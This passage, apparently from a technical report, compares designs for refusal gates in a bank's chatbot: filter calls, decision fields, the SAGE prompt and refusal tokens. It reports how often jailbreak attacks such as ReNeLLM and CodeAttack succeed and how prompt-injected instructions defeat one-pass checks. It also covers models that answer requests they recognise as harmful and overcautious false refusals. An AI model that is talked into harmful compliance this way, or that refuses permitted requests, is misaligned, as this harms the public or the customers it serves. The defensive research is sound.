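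Other evidence favours reasoning first. In the REALGUARD measurements, GuardReasoner-8B scored well above Llama Guard 3, although the two differ in far more than the order of their output. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a guard that reasons about a written policy, and argues that this flexibility sometimes justifies the extra computation and delay. *Protect* used a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its result may not hold for a large answering model. Many large models can also reason before they write any of the fields, in which case a decision at the start of the output still follows some reasoning, and the customer has to wait for that reasoning too.

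### Whether the format makes the decision less accurate

In classification, asking a model for JSON seems to interfere only slightly with answering the question, and masking its tokens seems to have only a small effect on which word it chooses. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Neither constrained decoding nor asking the model to state its confidence often made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

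Accuracy did fall, by 3 to 6 points on average, when Cook and Song replaced the labels with single-token codes such as letters. The bank's schema should therefore use words like "refuse" for its values, even if "B" would be slightly cheaper.

Results on other tasks vary more. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports lower accuracy with structured output for most combinations of open model, task and format, but almost no loss for recent closed models. Letting the open models reason freely before producing the structure recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of requesting JSON from that of enforcing it. Across three open models, requesting JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. An early score for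 Qwen3-8B was implausibly low because the output limit had cut off the model's reasoning, and a test of a merged gate could easily repeat this mistake.

Enforcement can also help. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models first reasoned freely about a letter puzzle and then gave their answer in JSON. Enforcing the format and the set of valid answers raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points, although the margins of error were wider than the gain for most models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcement changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points across three commercial models on 115 information-extraction tasks.

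*The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results in small models. Constraints help when they prevent syntax errors without disrupting the task. They do harm when they turn what would have been an obvious formatting error into a correctly formatted but wrong decision. This is a serious risk for a gate, because code can detect a malformed reply and retry, but it can't tell a wrong "answer" decision from a correct one. In the same study, schemas with a field for the model's rationale improved accuracy.

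None of these studies measured refusals, and an overall accuracy score could hide an effect that matters a great deal for a gate. If the format raised false refusals by one percentage point, the change would barely show in most of these tests. But with 100,000 requests, nearly all of them permitted, the bank would wrongly refuse about 1,000 more requests.

### Contradictory fields and forced answers

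The schema above allows four combinations of decision and answer, and only two of them make sense. If the decision is "refuse" but the answer field contains text, the code withholds the text and the customer gets the standard refusal. If the decision is "answer" but the field is empty, the customer gets nothing. A contradiction is harder to spot when the model writes "answer" and then politely declines in the text. The customer is refused, but the bank's statistics count the request as answered, so anyone evaluating the gate has to read a sample of the answers as well as count the decisions.

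There seem to be no published figures on how often the decision and the answer disagree. Valid structure does not guarantee correct content. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

A stricter schema can make matters worse. When OpenAI introduced its version of structured output in August 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that a schema had to list every field as required. If the answer field accepts only text, a model that has decided to refuse must still put some text there. In the forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer complained that the model invented values, and a reply pointed out that the schema gave it no other option. One remedy, suggested in *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, is to allow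 `null` in the field, as the bank's schema does.

A more thorough remedy, proposed in the first thread, is to offer the model two alternative schemas. In the bank's case, one would contain the decision "answer" and an answer field. The other would contain the decision "refuse" and a category, but no answer field. Under constrained decoding, the mask rules out an answer once the model writes "refuse". This works only if the decision comes first, because the software can't determine which schema applies until the model has written the decision. The model can still decline inside the answer field.

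### Refusals by the provider and broken output

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that output will always follow the schema, except when it is cut off at the token limit or the model refuses for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the API returns such a refusal as a separate value that code can detect.

A refusal of this kind is also a gate decision, but it doesn't come from the bank's policy. The bank should log it separately, since rewriting the bank's rules may not prevent it. Moving the gate into its own call may not prevent it either if that call goes to the same provider's model, which may refuse to classify the request. The bank can avoid the provider's refusals at the gate by running its own guard model, but the provider's model can still refuse in the answering call.

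Other output may fail to parse. Even with enforcement on, the three models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed its JSON check only 81% to 96% of the time, and one passed less often than without enforcement. If the guard's verdict is missing from its proper place, SentGuard's code looks for a keyword in the first line instead.

Every such fallback in a gate favours one kind of error. If 1% of outputs are unreadable and the code refuses them all, the false refusal rate rises by almost one percentage point. If the code passes them to an answering model, some forbidden requests will get through. The bank's code asks the customer to try again, which avoids both errors but requires another call. The code should do the same when a long answer hits the token limit, because treating it as a refusal would block permitted requests that need long replies.

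### Setting a threshold without a score

The word "refuse" does not show how close the decision was. If the provider returns token probabilities, the code can use the probability of "refuse" as a score and set a threshold, as with a guard model. Otherwise, the operator could ask the model to state its confidence or send the same request several times and count the verdicts.

Both substitutes performed poorly in Cook and Song's tests. They measured how well each confidence score separates correct labels from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Scores computed from token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77 on average, while stated confidence and repeated sampling reached only 0.57 to 0.66. Sampling also took ten calls per text and could only distinguish steps of 10%, which is too coarse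 for an operator to hold false refusals at 0.1%.

Adding a third value to the decision field is a simple partial solution. SentGuard can output "uncertain", and the operator chooses whether to treat that as safe or unsafe. This gives the operator two settings instead of one, though a continuous score allows far more.

Even with visible probabilities, a merged call makes it easier to tighten the threshold than to loosen it. Suppose the bank wants to refuse whenever the probability of "refuse" exceeds 0.2. If the model gives it 0.3 and writes "answer", the code can discard the answer. Now suppose the bank wants to refuse only above 0.8. If the model gives "refuse" 0.6 and writes it, there is no answer to show. The application has to call the model again, unless the bank runs the model itself and can set the decision during generation. The refusal-token experiments apply such a threshold during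 decoding. A filter-then-generate pipeline avoids this problem because the application applies the threshold before it requests an answer.

### Text that misleads both the decision and the answer

One objection to the merged call is that the model produces both the decision and the answer from a single reading of the text. If something in the bank's instructions, the earlier conversation or any documents the customer has uploaded leads the model to treat a forgery as legitimate, it will probably write "answer" in the decision field and then help with the forgery.

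Defenders of the merged design can reply that a separate filter call to the same model must also read the request, so text that misleads the model in one call may well mislead it in the other. On this view, an operator worried about such text needs a different model, because a second call to the same one mostly adds cost.

A separate call doesn't remove the exposure, but the filter is instructed only to classify the request, with no competing instruction to be helpful. That may matter because models sometimes recognise a request as harmful when asked to classify it and still answer it, the problem that motivated the SAGE experiments. The application can also leave uploaded documents and old messages out of the filter's input, although the filter will then miss requests that are harmful only in context.

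In the pipeline, a forbidden request also has to get past both the filter and the answering model. Suppose the filter misses 10% of forbidden requests, and the answering model alone would comply with 30%. If the two failures are independent, 3% of forbidden requests get a harmful answer. If the answering model complies with every forbidden request the filter misses, the figure is 10%. Using the same model for both roles probably moves the figure towards 10%. In a merged call, the model can also write "answer" in the decision field and then decline in the text, but having just written "answer" may make it less likely to decline.

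In the SELFDEFEND experiments, a second call to the same model helped greatly with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5, although the prompt was the same for both. The experiments compared a separate check with no check, so they don't show how much of the benefit a decision field in a single call would have provided.

### A fair test of the two designs

A direct test would run the same model, policy and requests twice, once with the gate in its own call and once with it as a field before the answer. No one seems to have published this comparison with both error rates, though a company may well have done it internally. A test by zihaoliu came fairly close because it included a configuration with a safety field. But its multi-call configuration also checked the finished answers, so a difference between the two wouldn't isolate the effect of moving the gate.

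A fair version needs three arms:

| Arm | Instructions to the model | Fields it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gate | Refusal policy only | Decision, category |
| Separate gate with full context | Refusal policy and the bank's standing instructions | Decision, category |
| Merged gate | Refusal policy and the bank's standing instructions | Decision, category, answer |

The middle arm helps identify the cause of any difference. In the merged arm, the model writes the decision before the answer, so the text of the answer can't affect the decision. If the merged gate does worse than the first arm, the cause must be in the prompt. It could be the additional instructions, which the middle arm also contains, or the request to write an answer, which only the merged arm contains.

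All three arms should use the same policy wording, schema enforcement method and thinking settings. The test set should include ordinary traffic, permitted requests that sound suspicious, and forbidden requests, both plain and disguised. The people who label the requests should not know which arm produced each decision. At a false refusal rate of 1%, even 5,000 permitted requests would yield only about 50 false refusals per arm, so a few hundred requests are not enough.

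The researchers should use a model that reveals its token probabilities, so they can choose a threshold for each arm that gives the same false refusal rate on one part of the data and compare misses on the rest. They should also report both error rates for the decisions as the model wrote them, since many operators have only those decisions to use. For requests that pass, they should generate answers and record what the customer would have seen, because the answering model may catch some of the gate's misses.

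Because every request goes through every arm, the analysis can focus on requests where two arms disagree. Suppose that, among the permitted requests, the merged gate alone wrongly refuses ten and the separate gate alone wrongly refuses two. If the designs were equally good, each of these twelve errors would be equally likely to come from either gate, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of a difference. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which the researchers would run separately on permitted and forbidden requests.

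Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, used the same test to compare ways of ranking diagnoses for 1,122 patients with rare diseases. Removing parts of the system that couldn't influence the ranking still changed the share of correct first diagnoses by up to 2.4 points, because the model's output varied between runs. Variation of that size could easily exceed the difference between a merged and a separate gate, so each arm would need several runs.

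## When the model recognises a harmful request but answers it: the SAGE experiments

Without a separate filter or a decision field, an operator relies on the answering model to refuse forbidden requests. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found that models often answer disguised harmful requests that they correctly label as harmful in a separate call. The researchers measured this *discrimination-generation gap*, the difference between how often a model recognises harmful requests when asked to classify them and how often it refuses them when asked to answer. They then tried to close the gap within a single call, using a prompt they named SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement).

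### Recognising a request and refusing it

The SAGE experiments tested five open models on 500 prompts from an attack called ReNeLLM, with each model receiving every prompt twice. In one call, the model had to say whether the prompt was harmful. In the other, it received the prompt as an ordinary message, and a GPT model judged whether its response was harmful.

| Model | Recognised as harmful | Safe response | Recognised, but harmful response | Not recognised, and harmful response |
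|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% of the prompts but withstood only 8%, a gap of 76 points. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Llama-3.1-70B recognised far more of the prompts than Llama-3.1-8B but gave fewer safe responses. The gap also depends on the attack. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 14 points with this attack but 66 points with another, DeepInception, where it recognised 100% of the prompts and withstood 34%.

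Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 393 of the 420 prompts it recognised as harmful, which counts against relying on unprompted refusal. If the bank tests a model by asking it to pick out requests for forged documents, and the model does well, the bank still doesn't know whether the model will refuse those requests from a customer.

The last column shows the share of prompts that would have got past both a filter call and an answering call to the same model. This helps answer the earlier question of whether text that misleads a model in one call will also mislead it in a second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 20.8%. It would be 15.8% if the two calls failed independently, so the failures tend to coincide. But the answering call alone gave harmful responses to 47.2% of prompts, so even this fairly weak filter would have cut harmful responses by more than half. For Gemma-2-9B, a filter call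 would have stopped nearly all of them.

However, Ding and colleagues didn't build this pipeline. All 500 prompts were harmful, so the recognition rates don't measure how many permitted requests the same filter would refuse.

### How the prompt works

SAGE places about 100 words of instructions before the user's text. The first part tells the model to analyse the request in two ways. It should look for harmful content and for attempts to bypass ethical guidelines, then break complex requests into their components to see whether an innocent-looking task contains something harmful. The second part is a rule for responding. If the model detects any harmful element, it should reply "I cannot assist with this request because" and give the reason. If the request is "completely safe", it should help. The user's text follows, so the whole design is

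response = LLM(analysis instruction + response rule + user's text)

where + simply means joining the texts end to end.

The model doesn't have to write out its analysis, and the gate decision appears only in the wording of the reply. The instructions should fit within the 200 tokens budgeted for refusal rules in the earlier cost example.

The response rule leans towards refusal, because a request that the operator wants to answer can still contain a harmful element. A customer might ask the bank how criminals forge payslips because an employee has just handed in a suspicious one. This question isn't "completely safe" in the prompt's sense, so an operator who adopted SAGE would probably want to replace its general wording with a specific policy.

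### Attack success with SAGE and other defences

Ding and colleagues tested three open models against seven attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, ReNeLLM, DeepInception, GPTFuzzer and CodeAttack. They compared SAGE with five other defences that need no training. Self-Reminder places a reminder to be responsible before and after the request, and ICD adds an example of a refusal. Intention Analysis has the model identify the user's intention before answering. Goal Prioritization has it write out thoughts that put safety before helpfulness. Self-Examination checks the output in a second call. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven attacks.

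| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 67% | 57% |
| Self-Reminder | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| ICD | 66% | 50% | 11% |
| Intention Analysis | 49% | 41% | 23% |
| Goal Prioritization | 16% | 5% | 22% |
| Self-Examination | 25% | 29% | 7% |
| SAGE | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The content of the instruction matters, since a general reminder to be responsible left much of the problem unsolved. The exact wording seems to matter less, because the success rates of the ReNeLLM and DeepInception attacks stayed between 0% and 4% when GPT-4o rephrased the SAGE prompt twice. SAGE did worst on Gemma-2-9B, where 14% of PAIR prompts and 18% of GPTFuzzer prompts still succeeded.

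In tests on three closed models, SAGE lowered the average success rate of two attacks from 97% to 0% on GPT-4o mini, from 85% to 0% on GPT-4o and from 13% to 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's low starting rate suggests that the gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it depends heavily on a model's safety training. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more without help, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with direct harmful requests in the zihaoliu test.

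### How counting refusal phrases affects the results

Ding and colleagues tested whether SAGE needs both the analysis instruction and the response rule in its prompt by removing one at a time and running the ReNeLLM and CodeAttack attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, the average attack success rate was 98% with no defence and 0% with SAGE. It rose to 84% without the analysis instruction and to 87% without the response rule. Qwen2.5-7B depended more on the response rule (58% attack success without it, 28% without the analysis instruction), while Llama-3.1-8B depended more on the analysis instruction (35% without it, 15% without the response rule). Ding and colleagues conclude that recognising harm doesn't lead to refusal unless the prompt explicitly connects the two.

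The figures for removing the response rule are hard to interpret, though, because the study counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The list includes "I cannot", which the model must write under the response rule. Without the rule, a model may refuse in words that aren't on the list, and the study would then count the refusal as a successful attack.

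GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5. In the CodeAttack test on Gemma-2-9B without the response rule, the phrase count gave an attack success rate of 86%, but the average harmfulness was only 1.16, so most of the replies it counted as successes must have been nearly harmless. Averaged over both attacks, harmfulness was 4.45 with no defence, 1 with SAGE, 3.58 with SAGE without the analysis, and 2.05 with SAGE without the response rule. By that measure, removing the analysis lost about three quarters of SAGE's benefit, while removing the response rule lost less than a third.

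Phrase lists can miss most refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) checked another such list against human labels for a reasoning model's responses to 50 harmful instructions. The list correctly identified every answer but only 36% of the refusals, while a guard model identified 88% of the answers and 84% of the refusals. A list can also mistake answers for refusals. The one used for SAGE includes "As an", so it could misclassify a harmful answer containing "As an example".

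The phrase list probably doesn't explain SAGE's low attack success rates, since average harmfulness with SAGE was between 1.06 and 1.28 on the three open models. But the list may exaggerate SAGE's lead over defences that don't tell the model how to phrase a refusal.

### Whether SAGE also refuses permitted requests

Ding and colleagues tested helpfulness on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Just-Eval, which rates answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and depth. With SAGE, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% to 71% on MMLU and stayed at 93% on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 88% to 91% on GSM8K. Average Just-Eval ratings fell slightly for all three open models. Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, from 4.70 to 4.42, mostly because its answers were less engaging.

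These results show that the model does not refuse everything, but none of the three tests is designed for permitted requests that sound harmful. A safety prompt may reduce misses simply by making the model refuse more often, including when it receives such permitted requests.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects in 13 models. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. They calculated

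*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A higher *d′* means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means the model is more willing to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

Changing the prompt mostly affected *c*. More specific instructions with a default for doubtful cases lowered average *c* from 0.506 to 0.363, but *d′* did not change significantly (2.36 to 2.41). For a model with those averages, misses would fall from 25% to 20% and false refusals would rise from 4.6% to 5.8%. If most of the bank's traffic is permitted, the extra false refusals could outweigh the reduction in misses.

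This doesn't show that SAGE works the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested undisguised requests from HarmBench and XSTest, and their prompts were much simpler than SAGE's. They also tested the three newest closed models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

A greater willingness to refuse can't easily explain SAGE's results on its own either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacks refused rose from 43% to 99%, which raises *z*(*H*) by 2.5. If the model had only become more willing to refuse, *z*(*FA*) would have risen by the same amount, turning a false refusal rate of 1% into 57%. There was no such rise on GSM8K, but its mathematics problems look nothing like attack prompts. A novelist's request for a crime scene, or a security team's request to analyse a suspicious email, would be a much harder test.

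### The comparison with a second call

Self-Examination uses the output check from Phute and colleagues' LLM Self Defense and replaces any answer that the model judges harmful with a standard apology. CodeAttack got past this check most often, with success rates of 86% on Gemma-2-9B, 82% on Qwen2.5-7B and 26% on Llama-3.1-8B. The check also lowered MMLU scores from 72% to 66% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 77% to 61% for GPT-4o mini, apparently by blocking legitimate answers.

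SAGE did better on average, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one call instead of two. Self-Examination uses one short question about the answer, whereas SAGE uses detailed instructions for analysing the request. Giving those instructions to a separate filter might have worked just as well, or better. SAGE also did worse on GPTFuzzer prompts with Gemma-2-9B, where 18% got past it, compared with 2% for Self-Examination.

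The speed comparison has a similar problem. The table gives the average seconds per request on one graphics processor. It includes Self-Reminder because that method uses a single call and has no separate check.

| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder, one call | 17.30 | 7.62 | 13.06 |
| Self-Examination, two calls | 27.05 | 12.45 | 14.43 |
| SAGE, one call | 6.99 | 4.02 | 5.60 |

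Half of the 100 requests in this test were attacks. SAGE answers most attacks with a short refusal, which lowers its average time, while Self-Examination often writes a long harmful answer before checking it. Avoiding a second call does not seem to be the main reason SAGE is faster. Self-Reminder also avoids one, but it took roughly twice as long as SAGE or more, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was only 1.4 seconds faster than Self-Examination.

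The time saved by using a single call depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an answer takes 10 seconds, a refusal one second and an output check three seconds. If half the requests are attacks and the model refuses them all, a single call averages 5.5 seconds, while the design with the output check takes 13, more than twice as long. If only 2% of requests are forbidden, the single call averages 9.8 seconds, and the design with the output check takes about a third longer.

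### The same check in one call and in two

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests the same kind of check in two stages and in a single pass. In the standard two-stage version, the model first identifies the user's intention and then writes the response. The one-pass version combines both steps in one prompt. On two Vicuna models, attack success was below 6% with either version. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, it was 39.0% with one pass and 6.1% with two stages. The two-stage version took 19.5 seconds per request on average, compared with 12.6 for the one-pass version.

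Separating the check from the answer therefore helped a weak model a great deal and stronger models much less. These figures cover only attacks. The two-stage version also isn't a filter-then-generate pipeline, because the model still decides in the second stage whether to answer. In the SAGE comparison, Ding and colleagues used the one-pass prompt as their Intention Analysis baseline, so their table doesn't show how the two-stage version would have performed.

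Another weakness of a one-pass check is that the user's text sits in the same prompt as the instruction to analyse it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the user's text included an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, and the one-pass intention check failed. Attackers can try to mislead a separate filter too, but once the filter returns "unsafe", ordinary code blocks the request, and the user's text cannot change that.

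SAGE is a self-check prompt that relies on the model both to judge whether a request is harmful and to act on that verdict. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested SAGE on several models and concluded that the strength of this kind of defence depends on whether the model tends to act on its own verdict. An operator therefore can't assume that good results on one model will carry over to another.

### Hidden states and attention

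Ding and colleagues also compared the models' internal states when classifying a request and when answering it. They recorded the state at the last token of each prompt for ordinary, plainly harmful and disguised requests, then reduced these states to two dimensions. A straight line separated the ordinary requests from the plainly harmful ones. Disguising a harmful request moved its state towards the ordinary side, and adding the instruction to classify it moved the state back towards the harmful side.

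For a second test, they deleted words from the prompt to see which ones most affected the output, then calculated what share of the words in the original harmful request were among the 15 most influential. For both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 16% when the model answered the request and 33% when it classified it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 21% and 30%.

The findings are correlational, so they don't establish that the instruction leads the model to refuse by making it pay attention to the harmful part of the request, though that explanation is plausible. An instruction full of words about harm could change the model's internal states and increase the influence of words like "stealing" without either change causing the refusal. A stronger test would alter the internal states while leaving the prompt alone and see whether the response changes.

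*SafeDepth* (2026) intervened directly on the model's computation but didn't test the SAGE prompt. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 (layers are the successive steps in which a model processes text). Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. Changing which later layers the model used could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even though the harmful intent was already detectable. These results support the idea that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes, but they don't show how an instruction like SAGE's connects them.

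### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, so they can examine the request without a special prompt, but this doesn't reliably close the gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. When Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, four attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average. With SAGE, none succeeded, and in its reasoning the model consistently identified the harmful content.

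In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three newer models, Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in their reasoning mode. They also report a gap between noticing a risk and refusing, particularly under attack. In one example, a model told to be responsible noted in its reasoning that an advertisement for an essential oil could spread harmful medical misinformation, then looked for a compromise and wrote the advertisement. However, they measured awareness by looking for words such as "harmful" in the reasoning, and their safety reminder contains that word, so some of the awareness they counted may just be the model repeating its instructions.

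The reminder was a version of Self-Reminder, the simple defence that left attack success at 25% to 50% in the SAGE experiments. On Qwen3-14B, it reduced attack success from 38.0% to 6.8% on HarmBench and from 47.2% to 14.4% on FORTRESS, a harder set. The model's score on XSTest, which penalises false refusals, rose from 0.871 to 0.931, and the two smaller models' XSTest scores also improved. This is encouraging for single-call designs, because the reminder reduced misses without obviously increasing false refusals. Perhaps a model that reasons first can make better use of a general instruction, but the experiment had no version without reasoning for comparison.

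Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a model's reasoning and final answer differ in safety. For gpt-oss-20B, the two never differed on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, but they differed on 5.8% of a second set. For four other models, they differed on 2.6% to 26.2% of StrongReject. The more common mismatch, the researchers report, is unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, which an operator who hides the reasoning from users can tolerate.

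The opposite case, safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer, matters more for a gate, and it wasn't rare in the weakest models. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 recognised the harm in its reasoning and moved to refuse or redirect on 65.8% of StrongReject requests, but only 61.0% of its final answers were safe. Since its reasoning and answer disagreed on 26.2% of the requests, at least 15% must have combined safe reasoning with a harmful answer. The same calculation gives at least 10% for an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. On requests without elaborate disguises, then, the gap between recognising harm and answering safely persists in some reasoning models and has nearly vanished in at least one other.

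When harmful intent is spread across a long text, a model first has to work out what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model with additional safety training. Both gave only safe responses when the harmful request appeared directly in the text. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. A gate that decides before any reasoning would probably struggle with such requests too.

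The timing of a safety check also affects false refusals. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserted a reminder into the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Placing the reminder at the start prevented nearly all harmful responses on AdvBench, but the two XSTest scores were only 0.37 and 0.56. Placing it after the first sentence raised those scores to 0.95 and 0.84 but gave weaker protection on another set of harmful requests. The paper's own method uses the model's attention patterns to choose the position, which is usually after the model has restated the request. This kept most of the protection, with XSTest scores of 0.89 and 0.81, and took about 9% more time. A model prompted to consider refusing before it has worked out what the user is asking may refuse too often.

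Developers can instead train the model to assess safety at a fixed point. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model to judge harmfulness as part of its reasoning. In one example, it answered a harmless question containing the word "weed", while a model trained to reason through safety policies refused. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moved the decision before the reasoning. On StrongReject and 500 ordinary requests, its models refused most harmful requests. They refused fewer ordinary requests than R2D, an earlier method with similarly strong protection, but in some settings still refused a noticeable share.

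## A trained first token as the gate: refusal tokens

A model can also be trained to give the whole gate decision in the first token of its output. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Refusal Tokens* because operators want different refusal rates for different kinds of request. With a refusal token, operators can adjust one finished model. This avoids the expense of training a separate model for each operator on a different mix of refusals.

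### How the model learns the token

A chat model's training data pairs requests with responses. Jain and colleagues put a special *refuse* token before each refusal and a *respond* token before each answer. Fine-tuning then teaches the model, as usual, to predict each token of the response from the request and the tokens before it.

If *x* is the request, *t* the first token and *y* the text that follows, the model gives the whole response the probability

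*p*(*t* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*)

Training raises both factors. The first is in effect a classifier, because it depends only on the request and has to predict whether the training data would pair that request with a refusal. The second makes the text fit the token. Given a new request, the trained model writes the token first, and the application removes it before showing the reply.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and CoCoNot, a collection of requests in five categories: requests with safety concerns, incomplete requests, unsupported requests (such as asking a text model for a picture), questions with no determinate answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. Only the first category is mainly about harm. If someone asks for a summary of an attached letter but attaches nothing, the model should point out that the letter is missing, and a bank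 probably wouldn't count that as a refusal. A refusal rate averaged over such categories is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would stop forgers.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot how lenders spot altered payslips. The model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.30 and the respond token 0.70. If the bank refuses at 0.5 or above, the server writes the respond token and the model continues with an answer. The bank can lower the threshold to 0.2 without retraining the model, and the server then writes the refuse token instead. After that, either the model continues with a refusal or the server stops there and shows the bank's standard text.

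The bank can also raise the threshold to make the gate more lenient. The server then writes the respond token and the answer follows in the same call, whereas a prompted decision field may need a second one.

A fixed threshold also makes the decision repeatable. Chat services often draw each token at random according to its probability, so a request with a refuse probability of 0.95 would get through once in 20 attempts on average. A forger who sent it 20 times would have a 64% chance of receiving the respond token at least once. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would refuse the same request every time.

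The bank has to choose its threshold by testing, because a refuse probability of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of such requests deserve a refusal. It could run 10,000 permitted requests through the model, record the refuse probability of each, and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest values exceed it, which gives a false refusal rate of 1% on those requests. It would then test a set of forbidden requests and count how many get through at the same threshold. Each test request needs only one output token, and the bank can reuse the recorded probabilities for every threshold it tries. Generating full answers of 500 tokens for the permitted requests would instead take about five million output tokens per threshold.

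### A separate token for each category

Jain and colleagues also trained models with one refuse token per category, so the operator can set a separate threshold for each. Suppose the bank is strict about forged documents, with a threshold of 0.10, and relaxed about off-topic requests, with a threshold of 0.40. For one request, the model gives "forged documents" a probability of 0.12, "off-topic" 0.25 and "respond" 0.63. The gate refuses the request as a possible forgery because 0.12 exceeds the 0.10 threshold. With a single refuse token at the combined probability of 0.37 and a threshold of 0.5, the model would have answered.

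These controls may not be fully independent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal in ordinary chat models and found a distinct pattern in the internal states for each. But pushing the internal states along any of these patterns produced much the same trade-off between refusing forbidden requests and refusing permitted ones. A threshold on an output token is a different intervention, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but a bank that loosens one category should check whether its errors in the others change.

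The main follow-up so far, *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026), uses the trained model for another purpose. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues found that training a Llama 3 8B on the category tokens produces a separable pattern in its internal states for each category, and they used these patterns to steer refusals during generation. Ashwinee Panda worked on both this paper and the original, so it extends the earlier work rather than independently replicating it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites the follow-up as part of wider work on whether models have one refusal mechanism or several. There seems to be no published account of a commercial service that sets its refusals with such a token.

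### When the text doesn't follow the token

As with a decision field, the text that follows the token may contradict it. The model may write the respond token and then decline, or write the refuse token and then comply. Complying after the refuse token does no harm if the server stops generation at that token.

The model may even learn from its training data to ignore the token. Every forbidden request in the data comes with both a refuse token and a refusal, so the model can predict the text from the request alone. The token and the request conflict only after training, when an operator's threshold overrides the model's choice of token, and the training data contains no examples of that.

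Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, deliberately trained on such conflicts. They added a switch inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The switch is set to 1 for "help" and 0 for "refuse". Their training set paired the same request with a helpful response when the switch was 1 and a refusal when it was 0, so the model had to use the switch to determine which to write. In normal use, a classifier inside the model sets the switch based on the request, but an operator can also set it by hand.

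They tested this on XSTest, with its safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Switch held at "refuse" | 0.0% | 100% |
| Switch held at "help" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Switch set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

When the switch was set to "refuse", the model always refused. Setting it to "help" roughly restored the behavior of the original model, which still refused 39% of unsafe prompts because of its earlier training. An operator who disables the gate this way may therefore still get refusals.

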